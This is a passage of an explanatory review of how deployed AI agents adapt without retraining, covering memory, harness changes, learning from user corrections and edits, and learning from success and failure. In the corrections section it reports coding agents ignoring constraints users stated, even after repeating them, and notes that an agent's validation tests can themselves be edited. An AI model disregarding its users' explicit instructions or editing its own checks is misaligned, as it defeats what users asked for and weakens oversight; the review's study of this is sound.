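# How deployed AI agents adapt without retraining: learning from corrections, failures and changing environments

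## What a deployed agent can change after training ends

An AI agent is a language model, or a robot's control policy, that takes a sequence of actions through tools, observes the results and continues until a task ends. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs tests, and a customer-service agent looks up orders and issues refunds. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it responds to an input. Developers usually freeze these weights when they deploy the agent. This section is about what can still change in the agent's behaviour after that, and how.

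Fixing an agent's weights before deployment is a long-standing practice. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls it "train-then-fix" and notes that many famous successes of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, relied on it. The backgammon program TD-Gammon, the Go program AlphaGo and OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, all stopped learning before they competed. This works well for a match, which is short and has fixed rules, but less well for an agent that works inside one company's systems for a year. Such an agent starts each session with only its general training and whatever text its operator supplies. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of agent design by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), says that every new session begins with "partial amnesia" unless an outside system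 keeps the state from earlier ones.

### Two routes: the context and the weights

A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language-model agent one can write it as

π_θ(action | context)

where θ stands for the weights, the bar means "given", and the context is all the text the model reads before it acts: its instructions, the history of the current task, any notes from earlier tasks. Experience can alter these probabilities by altering the context or by altering θ. Changing behaviour through the context alone is in-context learning.

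Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, start from the same expression and compare storing experience in the context with storing it in the weights. Adding experience to the context requires no training, takes effect on the next task and leaves the weights intact. But the context has a size limit, so new experience leaves less room for old, and the model has to process the extra text every time. Experience stored in the weights takes up no context, but updating them requires a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on others. A developer can also read a note and delete it, whereas a fact in the weights, as Zhou and colleagues point out, is spread over billions of parameters, and editing it risks side effects elsewhere.

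The formula leaves out an important practical component, the software around the model, which engineers call the harness. It includes the tools, the memory store (files or records that persist between tasks) and the code that selects what to put in the context. *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this software by treating a deployed system as a pair, π = (π_θ, π_S), where π_S covers persistent tools, code, memories and structured knowledge. A stored lesson acts by entering the context, while a new date-conversion script changes which actions the model can take and what they return, but neither changes θ.

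Changes to stored text and to the harness clearly count as adaptation without retraining. Small weight updates for a single deployment are a borderline case. They usually train an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a model whose original weights stay fixed, so the base model remains the same for everyone else. Periodic retraining does not count, however often it happens. For example, Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that Behdin and colleagues describe, handles over 400 million requests a day and goes from deployment to fresh feedback data in one and a half to two hours. Each round of retraining still produces a new model version for its users.

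### One agent, three tasks

Suppose an online furniture shop deploys a customer-service agent and allows it ten tool calls per case. If the agent resolves the case, its score is the share of the ten calls it did not use; if it fails, the score is zero.

The first customer wants a refund for a lamp, but looking up the order number returns a "not found" error. After several failed attempts, the agent discovers that orders from before March are in an old database and need the prefix "L-". It issues the refund on the eighth call and scores 0.2. The second customer wants a refund for a chair, also from before March. The third only asks when a recent order will arrive, which takes one call to answer.

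The operator runs the agent through these cases twice, wiping its memory after each task in one run. In the other run, the agent keeps a note about the prefix and handles the chair in three calls.

| Task | Score, memory wiped | Score, memory kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund, old order | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2. Refund, another old order | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3. Delivery date, recent order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

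The run with the wiped memory is the stateless baseline. Its scores rise from 0.2 to 0.9 because the last question was easy, although the agent has learned nothing. Only the middle step in the scores with memory reflects learning, even though the whole series looks like a learning curve. Subtracting the baseline score from the score with memory on each task separates learning from differences in task difficulty.

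This is how Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure learning. A stateless system acts on the current task alone, π(x_t). A stateful one acts on the task and the history before it, π(x_t, H_{t−1}). The gain on task t is

g_t = r_t(stateful) − r_t(stateless)

and the gain on a whole sequence is the sum. Whatever makes a task easy or hard for that system appears in both terms and cancels. A strong model can thus post high scores with no gain, while a weaker one improves a good deal and still scores lower. The subtraction only works if both runs use the same model, tools and budget. Luck also has to average out, since language models sample their outputs: *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) subtracts the mean of five stateless runs rather than a single one. Gain can be negative, too. Had the shop moved its old orders to the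 new database before the second customer wrote in, the note about the prefix would have cost calls instead of saving them.

The remaining choice is when the agent may learn. If it wrote its note after the lamp refund, tried that refund again and scored 0.7, the improvement would be poor evidence of how it would handle the next customer. Under the score-then-update rule, the evaluator therefore records the score on each task before letting the agent learn from it. Mirtaheri and colleagues allow repeated rounds of attempts at a task but count only the first, so that each score tests what the agent learned from earlier tasks. They trace the scheme to "prequential" evaluation, a statistical idea from Dawid (1984), in which every item serves as a test before it serves as training data. The average includes the early tasks, when the memory is still nearly empty, so the order of the tasks can matter,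 and they run five orders. Under this protocol, their best method of replaying past attempts in the context raised a frozen model's mean success from 28.8% to 49.4%, which shows that learning through the context can improve performance substantially.

### From image classifiers to language agents

Much of the vocabulary comes from image recognition, where early work on test-time adaptation changed the model's weights. A classifier trained on clear photographs does badly on photographs full of snow or sensor noise, and in deployment it has no correct labels to learn from. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a second task whose labels can be generated automatically. The program rotates the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. The network has shared lower layers and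 two upper branches, one for recognising the object and one for predicting the rotation. For each new image, the program adjusts the shared layers with ten small training steps on the rotation task, classifies the image, and then discards the adjustment. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the result for the next image. The two versions are an early form of the distinction between stateless and stateful adaptation. On heavily corrupted images, the online version often beat the same network with fixed weights by more than 10%, and it never did worse by more than 0.2%.

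That method needs the rotation branch in place from the start. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) removed this requirement and coined the term "fully test-time adaptation" for adapting with only a finished model and unlabelled data. Tent makes the model more confident by reducing the entropy of its predictions, H = −Σ p log p over the possible classes, which is high when probability is spread across many classes and low when it is concentrated on one. After each batch, Tent adjusts the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers, which make up under 1% of the parameters, to lower H for the next batch. On a standard set of corrupted images, the error fell to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the normalisation statistics alone.

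Tent treats confidence as a proxy for correctness, but a model can be confident and wrong. When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, its error rate was 71.3% without adaptation and 79.8% with Tent. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports later findings that adapting on very uncertain samples can hurt performance, and that errors may accumulate as the model keeps adapting. A system that learns from its own outputs, including one that generates text, has no guarantee that those outputs are correct.

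Language agents began adapting through their context in 2023. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent that fails a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it on the next try, with its weights unchanged. It completed 130 of 134 text-based household tasks over 12 trials, but each trial repeated the same tasks. Under score-then-update, only the first trial would count, when the agent had no reflections to read. The result therefore shows recovery from failure on repeated tasks and leaves open whether the reflections help with new ones.

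Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, came closer to testing that. Their agent plays the building game Minecraft by writing programs and stores the ones that work in a growing library. It can only query its model, GPT-4, so it cannot change the weights. The researchers moved the agent to a new world, emptied its inventory and gave it four tasks it had not seen, with three trials each. With the library, it succeeded in all twelve trials, averaging 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task. Without the library, it succeeded in eleven of twelve, averaging 26 to 36 rounds. Comparing the two conditions suggests that the library improved speed more than ability.

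### Why an agent should go on learning

Behdin and colleagues argue that the best agents never stop learning when they still receive a reward signal after release and their world is too complex to master in advance, because the conditions of deployment keep changing in four ways. The agent's own actions change its world. At the furniture shop, for example, generous refunds may attract more refund requests. Outside conditions change, as when the warehouse replaces its software. Goals change when management rewrites the returns policy. And some cases are new, because no finite training set contains every complaint a customer can think of. If the agent is retrained only at intervals, its performance declines until somebody notices and orders another round, then starts to decline again.

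They concede that a checkers program that has provably solved the game has nothing left to learn, and that an agent whose reward signal is missing or untrustworthy has nothing to learn from. Their best real example is Lyft's 2021 system for matching riders with drivers, which updated itself from live outcomes. Every match moves a driver and so changes the next decision. Lyft alternated between policies in production to check the effect, and credits the system with over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Cursor Tab showed 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, though these figures alone don't show whether the improvement came from constant updating or just from a better model. Neither example involves a language model with fixed weights that keeps written notes. They are more reserved about in-context learning, and regard it as an open question whether a finite context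 can support the exploration and the tracing of outcomes to causes that long deployments demand.

Lin and colleagues do make the case for language models. In their example an agent computes response times from a cloud platform's logs, until an update renames a field and the agent starts failing. Fine-tuning the whole model over one renamed field is costly and may damage other abilities. Saving the failure as text leaves the model to work out the new format afresh each time. Thinking longer has the same defect, since the agent pays for the same discovery again and again. They would have a second agent, the "evolver", diagnose the cause, write a new parser and commit it only if it passes a validation gate:

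π_{t+1} = π_t with the change applied, if the tests pass; otherwise π_{t+1} = π_t

Local changes of this kind also spare the operator from sending private data away for central retraining.

Their experiment partly supports this. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a suite of apps, the evolver learned from 50 tasks before the agent attempted 50 others. Task completion rose from 32% to 64% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 56% to 82% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only from 86% to 90% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of two tasks. Because all the learning took place before the test, the results show that an agent can reuse what it built, but not that a static agent gets worse as its environment changes, which the argument assumes.

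### Why a policy should stay as it is

If an agent's weights and memory store don't change between tasks, customers will use the same agent that was tested before release. Testers can catalogue its failures, and investigators can rerun an incident under the same conditions, apart from random sampling. A policy that modifies itself loses these advantages because, as *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) observes, a fixed test set captures it at only one point in time. The paper proposes evaluating the whole course of change, which is much more work than testing before release.

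An agent's behaviour depends on its memory as well as its weights, so freezing the weights does not secure these benefits. The furniture agent behaved differently on the chair than it had on the lamp, with θ identical, because a note had been added to its memory in between. Anyone who approved the agent when its memory store was empty approved a different policy. Reproducing its behaviour on a given day requires the model version and a copy of the store from that day, which is feasible if somebody keeps the copies.

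European law already addresses some of these changes. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, whose wording predates the Digital Omnibus amendment to the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment when it is substantially modified. Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which arguably covers changes to a memory store as well as to weights. The exemption is a poor fit for an agent whose purpose is to learn what its provider did not foresee.

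Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is risky too, since it either degrades as the world changes or needs people to intervene. That is a good reason not to test an agent once and then leave it alone, but it helps less with how to test an agent that keeps changing. They quote Lyft's engineers as saying that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy. Lin and colleagues also try to let an agent change while keeping it reliable, in their case with a validation gate. When they removed the gate, performance fell further than when they removed any other component, as defective tools (some with syntax errors) accumulated in the store. But a gate catches only what its tests cover, and in their design the tests can be edited too.

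## Learning from user corrections and edits

People who work with deployed agents often correct them. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of open-source developers working with coding agents. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. Such an agent therefore learns what its user wants mostly from interruptions and objections.

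The same complaints also tend to recur. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of the same dataset, and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected. The most common complaint, at 38%, was that the agent had violated a constraint the developer had stated explicitly. Its share grew over the period, even though objections per turn became rarer overall. After a session with such an episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Difficult repositories alone could explain this pattern, but so could agents starting every session with no record of the last complaint.

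### From a remark to a rule

If a developer tells a coding agent to "clean temporary files before finishing", several steps must succeed for that remark to change what the agent does next month. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software layer that handles each step explicitly while the agent's own model stays frozen.

The system first uses a language model to check each user message, on its own, for anything that might be a lasting correction. When uncertain, the model tends to let the message through. "Refactor this file" is only a task, so it is filtered out. The cleaning remark passes, and the model then uses the recent conversation to work out what it refers to, perhaps some debug scripts that the agent wrote while hunting for a bug. The conversation is used only to clarify the remark, because every stored requirement must rest on the user's own words.

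The next step is to decide whether the remark should apply to later tasks. If the developer had said "for this refactor only", TellOnce would follow the instruction now and store nothing. Zhou and colleagues tested this judgement on 192 instructions written so that the right answer was known in advance. The system rejected all 48 that concerned only the current task and held back all 24 that left unclear when they should apply. It stored 113 of the 120 that should have lasted, but two judges agreed that the stored version kept the full meaning in only 105.

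A lasting rule also needs a scope. It might hold everywhere or only in one project, and it might have conditions and exceptions. The cleaning remark becomes something like "before stopping, remove temporary or debug files introduced during the task". Without the last four words, an agent might delete files that the developer had made. If the developer later adds that log files should stay, the agent should add that exception to this rule, because a separate note would seem to contradict it.

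TellOnce therefore compares each new correction with its existing rules, and keeps, revises, replaces or adds to them. It removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it. In 16 cases from real correction logs, it chose the right kind of update in 15, but it also picked the right rule to update in only 13. Most of the errors occurred in libraries with several similar rules.

Weeks later, the developer asks for a new feature. The system selects the rules that seem relevant and adds them to the agent's context, with a reminder that the user's current instructions take precedence. Selection becomes less accurate as the library grows. With 47 rules, the system found 93% of the relevant ones, and 85% of what it selected was relevant. With 497 rules, those figures fell to 80% and 70%. So an agent that has worked with the same person for years may fail to recall a correction even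 if it recorded it correctly.

Finally, TellOnce checks the result. Ordinary code can check a few kinds of requirement, such as a word limit. Deciding which files count as temporary takes judgement, so the cleaning rule would need a second language model to inspect the final state of the workspace. If debug files remain, the agent has to revise its work, up to three times per user message, and it may appeal once against a verdict. When the evidence is insufficient, for example because nothing recorded which files the agent had created, the verdict is "unknown", which neither blocks the agent nor counts as compliance.

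### Remembering a correction and obeying it

Zhou and colleagues tested whether an agent could do without most of this machinery and behave correctly if the old remark were simply in its context. In 32 long transcripts of one developer's daily work with coding agents, they found 142 cases in which the agent's behaviour went against a correction. They turned some of these cases into 19 test tasks with 29 checks, leaving the preferences under test out of the task prompts. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of access to what the developer had said in the remaining cases.

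| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scope and checks | 70.1% |

Mem0 supplied at most five memories per task, so retrieval may explain part of its shortfall. But agents given exactly the right rules still broke almost half of them. Removing the irrelevant rules made no difference, so clutter doesn't explain these failures. Some agents acknowledged the correction, or even repeated it in their plan, and then didn't carry it out. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task.

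A rule in the context makes some actions more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The cleaning rule is especially hard to follow because it applies at the very end of a long run, when the agent read it long ago and everything recent in its context is about the feature it is building. In records of real sessions, Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of constraint violations to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, though this category includes cases where no more specific cause fitted. Lost context explains only about 4% of all episodes. They suggest that training may be responsible, because developers can easily reward code that passes its tests but have more trouble measuring whether an agent respected someone's wishes along the way.

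The diagnostic's absolute percentages deserve little weight because they come from one person's preferences, and the researchers kept only recurring grievances, which favours rules that models tend to break. The comparison between rows is more informative, although the last row differs from the one above it in two ways, since its rules had explicit conditions as well as checks. Nearly a third of the preferences still went unmet.

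### Do corrections carry over to later tasks?

The larger experiments track how corrections affect later behaviour. Zhou and colleagues used the travel-planning part of MemoryArena, as well as ClawArena, in which agents work through sequences of questions in a changing workspace. A language model simulated three users, each with a hidden list of preferences, and corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections.

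The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the agent violated at least one applicable preference. PGMem, the strongest competitor, is a memory system that links facts about a user in a graph. "Rules as text" means the agent saw the relevant TellOnce rules but nothing checked its work.

| Test and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | Rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
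| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

The full system had the fewest violations in every row. On MemoryArena, the column for rules as text shows that almost all of the improvement came from writing the corrections as clear rules with a scope, and checking added at most three points. On ClawArena, however, checking cut violations by a further 15 or 16 points with every model, and with Haiku that was more than the text had achieved. So how a system words and scopes a correction matters at least as much as whether it enforces it, and enforcement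 matters most where the text has little effect. The estimates are rough because there were only three simulated users. For Luna on ClawArena, the standard deviation across users was 16 points with rules as text.

Following more preferences did not make the agents better at the tasks themselves. On ClawArena, for example, Luna scored 77.4% without memory and 77.2% with TellOnce. That isn't surprising, since a preference for clean workspaces has little to do with whether an answer is correct.

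A third experiment used corrections about the work itself. On SWE-Together, a set of coding tasks built from real user sessions, another simulated user supplied missing information and pointed out faults. TellOnce learned from 60 tasks and then attempted 49 others. Its first submissions on the new tasks show most clearly what it had carried over, because the simulated user hadn't yet commented. Their mean quality was 38.2 with Luna and 38.6 with Sol, compared with 36.4 and 37.0 for the same models without memory across tasks. After the full conversation, the gain was 0.6 points for Luna and 5.4 for Sol. Corrections from earlier projects seem to help a little with new ones, though much less than they help an agent respect a standing preference.

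### What checking costs

Some rules cannot be checked automatically. Zhou and colleagues tested the system's check builder on 31 clearly stated rules. It correctly declined to build checks for 19 of them, because nothing the system could observe while running would show whether the agent had complied. For eight of the other 12, it produced a check that passed all of its own test examples. Rules without a working check can only remain as text, which the agent may not follow.

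The checks can also be wrong. In a separate test on 48 pieces of work, the language-model judge missed one violation and reported two that hadn't happened. A false alarm may lead the agent to change work that was already right, which is presumably why TellOnce allows appeals. Selecting rules, judging results and revising work also require extra computation. The experiments did not give every method the same amount of computation, so some of the advantage over simpler memory systems may come from using more of it on each task.

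The size of the effect may also be overstated because one model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the simulated corrections, turned them into rules, ran the checks and graded the final answers. The grader was not told which method had produced each answer, but an agent that revises its work until it passes one copy of a model's checks has an advantage when another copy grades it. Human users might have been harder to please.

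### Correcting the output instead of the agent

In some business settings, developers can avoid the compliance problem by correcting the agent's output afterwards instead of relying on the agent to obey. *AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system that does this without changing the agent, using invoice processing as the worked example.

Suppose the agent keeps rejecting one supplier's invoices because they lack a form that this supplier doesn't need. A subject expert opens a case and explains the error in ordinary language. A language model uses the explanation to draft a rule, with conditions such as the supplier's name and the reason for rejection. The program then checks whether the rule matches this case and searches a sample of other cases for unintended matches. If it finds any, the model narrows the conditions, for example by amount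 or type of service, and the program repeats the test. After three rounds, the expert sees the rule, with a warning if unintended matches remain, and decides whether to approve it.

Once the rule is approved, ordinary code compares the agent's output with the rule's conditions, so the same output always triggers the same rule. The correction may set a field to a known value. In harder cases, a language model fills in particular fields or resumes a case the agent abandoned too early. The system keeps the original output alongside the corrected one, and an administrator can switch the rule off.

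This approach suits work that ends in structured fields, where a program can identify exactly what to change. Correcting an unsuitable software design this way would be much harder. The paper reports that the software runs and has a test suite, but gives no accuracy figures from before and after the corrections. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues also overstate what their testing loop does when they write that it guarantees rule correctness. The loop can show that a rule matches the case the expert had in mind and leaves a sample of other cases alone, but not that the expert is right or that next year's invoices will resemble the sample.

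### Inferring preferences from edits

Many users fix an agent's mistakes without explaining what was wrong. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports that users edited the code themselves in 59% of the sessions in the *SWE-chat* data. An edit shows the result the user wanted but not the reason. If a user shortens an email the agent drafted, the agent may have been too wordy in general, too wordy for that recipient, or wrong to include the deleted sentence.

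Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, gave this problem its standard form, which they call PRELUDE. In round t the agent produces a text y_t and the user changes it to y′_t. The agent tries to keep the total editing effort small:

total cost = Σ Δ(y_t, y′_t)

where Δ counts the word fragments that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Their method, CIPHER, keeps the model frozen. After a substantial edit, it asks the model to describe in words the preference that would best explain the change, and stores the description with the document it came from. For a new document it retrieves the descriptions attached to the most similar earlier ones, merges them, and puts the result in the prompt. The user can read and change the descriptions.

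In 200 rounds with a user simulated by GPT-4, the best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The simulated user wanted news articles retold for small children but encyclopaedia pages as bullet points. Two simpler methods that inferred a single preference for all documents did worse on summaries than an agent that learned nothing, with total edit distances of about 58,000 and 65,000 against 48,000. Applying a correction too broadly can therefore be worse than ignoring it, because it misleads the agent on every document where the correction doesn't apply. The same two methods did help on emails, where the user's preferences were perhaps more alike.

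It is less clear that these methods work with people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested simplified versions of two such methods, one that shows the model earlier edits as examples and one that keeps a running list of inferred preferences. With a simulated user, both beat the baseline after a single edit. When human participants then revised ten summaries each, the examples brought no significant improvement. The preference list did, but that group had only eight people, and they had mostly just cut sentences. The researchers attributed the improvement to fatigue and concluded that neither method had helped.

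The edits may explain this. For an audience of children, the simulated user's versions averaged 157 tokens and the human ones 88. The simulated user also rewrote in a more extreme and consistent style, which makes a preference easy to infer. People often made only minimal edits, and leaving a summary unedited could mean they were either satisfied or bored. The method also recorded preferences too vaguely to use. For example, it noted that a user had shortened the text significantly but didn't record any lengths, and later summaries got no shorter.

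The study is too small to settle the matter. Only 30 of its 76 recruits remained after exclusions, it used the older GPT-4o, and its methods, unlike CIPHER, did not look for similar documents. Still, it gives good reason to distrust large gains measured with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues, however, checked their simulator against the records of five AI researchers. It predicted well when a person would object, with 95% recall and 86% precision, but identified the preference behind the objection only about two-thirds of the time.

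### Fine-tuning on the same edits

A developer can also train the model on the edits. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that one edit contains several training signals. The edited text is an example to imitate. Paired with the original, it shows which version the user preferred. The amount of editing is a third signal, which reinforcement learning can train the model to reduce.

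Which signal works best depends on the user. If people turn drafts into exactly what they want, imitation is sensible. If they stop as soon as a draft is tolerable, as many of the participants who revised summaries seem to have done, imitation teaches the model to write tolerable drafts, whereas the preference signal is still valid because the edited version is at least better than the original. Misra and colleagues therefore train several versions and choose among them after deployment. In round t the system uses the version with the lowest value of

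C/N − α√(log t / N)

where C is the editing that this version has caused so far, N is the number of times the system has used it, and α sets how much the system favours versions it has rarely tried. In tests with simulated users, this combination did better than training on any one signal, and it could adjust when the users in deployment differed from those in the training data.

Only the choice among versions happens during deployment. The rest is retraining, which needs many edits before it can begin, while CIPHER can use the first one. Gao and colleagues add that the cost of training grows with the number of users, and that training may undo safety properties the developer tested before release. Retraining may still be better when many people make the same edits, or when a preference is hard to put into words. Neither paper compares the two approaches on human users.

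### When the correction itself is the problem

Real corrections are often unclear, inconsistent or wrong, unlike most of those discussed so far. When TellOnce can't determine what a rule means or where it applies, it doesn't store the rule. How well this works depends on the underlying model. In the controlled test, two models held back all 24 instructions with an unclear trigger, while Claude Haiku 4.5 held back only 18. Waiting is safe, but the user will have to complain again. Agents seldom ask the user to clarify, although this would often be quicker.

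Conflicts between requests are easier to handle when the user's wording shows whether the new one is temporary. "Be detailed this time" makes an exception to an earlier request for short answers, while "from now on, be more detailed" replaces it. But people often change their minds without saying so. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which users' preferences changed partway through. An agent that could only ask questions before acting rarely asked any after the change, even though it was now systematically wrong. Apparently it treated the old preferences as settled. Agents that received corrections after acting adapted quickly, but those that could not ask first made more errors at the beginning. Corrections matter most once an agent is confident about a preference that has since changed. TellOnce has not been tested this way over a long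 period, since its trials of rule updates were mainly small and controlled.

Mistaken corrections are even harder to handle, because the methods described here mostly check whether a rule captures what the user meant, not whether the user was right. If a developer wrongly insists that a function is unused and may be deleted, a careful system will record the instruction faithfully, apply it to the right project and enforce it. TellOnce offers some protection by instructing the agent not to treat learned rules as facts about the task. In a business, a second approver might catch the error, and Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues recommend one in some cases. The *SWE-Touch* benchmark tests a version of this problem by inserting user edits that concern the relevant code but conflict with completing the task. An agent that always defers to the user will fail the task, but quietly reverting the edit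 would overrule the user. In many such cases, it would be sensible to point out the conflict and ask.

One way to avoid storing bad rules is to let the user decide each time what to reuse. *Promptile* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extracts instructions from people's chat histories and offers the relevant ones as movable fragments when they write a new prompt. Sixteen students used it for one reading task and ordinary ChatGPT, with its memory switched on, for another. They typed an average of 51 characters per task with Promptile and 92 with ChatGPT, but took no less time. Fifteen of the sixteen changed at least one suggestion, and they deleted more than one per task. Although the students had originally written these instructions themselves, many didn't fit the new task. An agent that applied them automatically would have had to decide without help when each one was relevant.

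Studies of this kind with real users are still few and small. The large collections of coding sessions show how often people correct agents, but those sessions were not experiments on agent learning. The two studies with human participants took about an hour or less per person and concerned summaries and reading. None of the work described here measured how often people had to repeat corrections over weeks of using an agent that learned from them.

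## Learning from success and failure

A correction shows an agent what it should have done, but after most tasks the agent learns only whether it succeeded, such as whether a refund went through or a program passed its tests. It then has to work out on its own what to do differently next time. To do that, it needs a record of what it did, an assessment of the result, a guess about which step made the difference, and a rule it can apply later.

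### From an attempt to a lesson

*Reflexion* is a 2023 method in which an agent writes down what went wrong before trying again. In one example, the agent is in a simulated bedroom and has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, finds a mug on desk 1 and picks it up. Desk 1 also has a lamp, but the agent goes to desk 2, which has none, and twice tries to switch on a lamp there. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

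Shinn and colleagues divide the work among three components. The actor produces the record of actions and observations. An evaluator uses the record to judge the attempt. In the household tasks, the evaluator can be a simple rule that counts an attempt as failed after 30 actions or when the agent keeps repeating one action with the same result. A language model then reads the record and the evaluation, decides which step was at fault, and writes a short reflection for the next attempt. The agent sees at most its last three reflections.

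An agent that improves after reflecting on a failure has not necessarily understood its mistake. After the failure with the mug, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, still took the mug first, then switched on the lamp and succeeded. Its diagnosis was wrong, or at least unnecessary, and it succeeded because it had noted the lamp's location in passing.

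Shinn and colleagues also tested the components separately, on 50 hard programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in a single attempt. When it reflected on its programs without running any tests, it solved only 52%, apparently because it edited programs that were already correct. When it ran tests it had written itself but skipped the reflection, it stayed at 60%. With both, it reached 68%. The drop and the gain are each only four problems, so the exact figures mean little, but they fit the idea that knowing whether a program failed and explaining why are each of limited use alone.

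A reflection of this kind only has to help with the task it came from. *ExpeL* (2023) tests whether lessons also help with other tasks. Its agent gathers experience on a set of training tasks, extracts general insights in words, and applies them to separate evaluation tasks, where it did better than agents without such insights. The insights have to hold across tasks, so a detail such as the location of a lamp in one bedroom would not help.

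### How much the feedback contains

Suppose the furniture shop's agent fails to refund an old order because it left out the prefix "L-". Without outside feedback, it can only reread its own record and judge whether the refund went through. With an outcome verdict, it learns only that the refund failed. With an error message such as "order not found", it can look for the mistake in the order number. A verified solution, such as the steps a colleague later used to issue the refund, includes the missing prefix.

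*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared all of these except the verified solution on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model attempted the same question up to 20 times, with its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context. The table gives the average percentage correct in the best round.

| Test | No feedback | Own judgement | Pass or fail | Test output |
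|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 77.8 | 82.2 | 89.1 | – |
| OmniMath, olympiad mathematics | 65.2 | 67.5 | 79.6 | – |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple-choice science | 80.0 | 81.0 | 99.5 | – |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 72.6 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| LiveBench, programming | 60.2 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 75.8 |

More informative feedback usually helped more. LiveCodeBench was an exception, possibly because its feedback came only from each problem's public tests, which a wrong program can pass.

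The near-perfect score on GPQA Diamond is unimpressive because each question has only four options. A model that never repeats a rejected answer must reach the right one by its fourth attempt, whether or not it understands the question. Right-or-wrong feedback can therefore be very useful for retrying a question even if the model learns almost nothing from it. Elimination can't explain the gains in mathematics, where there are far too many possible answers, but those gains are also on questions the model has already attempted.

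Tu and colleagues had GPT-5 examine 6,630 cases in which a wrong answer became right, and GPT-5 attributed just under half of them to the feedback. In programming, it attributed 30% to the model rereading the task's requirements. Some of what looks like learning from feedback therefore comes from the model looking at the task again. Most of the improvement also comes early. On AIME, three smaller models gained an average of 16.7 points in the first 20 rounds and only 2.2 in the next 30.

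Different kinds of feedback can complement each other. On a test of 30 AIME problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% using its own critiques, 70% using verdicts and 76.7% using both, though using both solved only two more problems than using verdicts alone. On OmniMath, adding critiques to verdicts did not help.

*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) also tested learning from error messages. Four models retried 32 programming problems after being shown runtime errors and failed test cases, and all four did better than they had with a single attempt. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, gained more than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini. But the researchers had picked the problems that the models failed most often, and the models would probably have solved some of them on a second try without feedback.

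### Ninety-seven banking tasks, four times each

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compared verdicts with verified solutions in a setting closer to real deployment. The agent works for a bank and handles 97 tasks from a version of the benchmark τ-bench, with another language model playing the customer. It starts without business rules and has to search about 700 policy documents for them. A task counts as solved if the bank's database ends in the correct state. The agent attempted every task once in each of four rounds.

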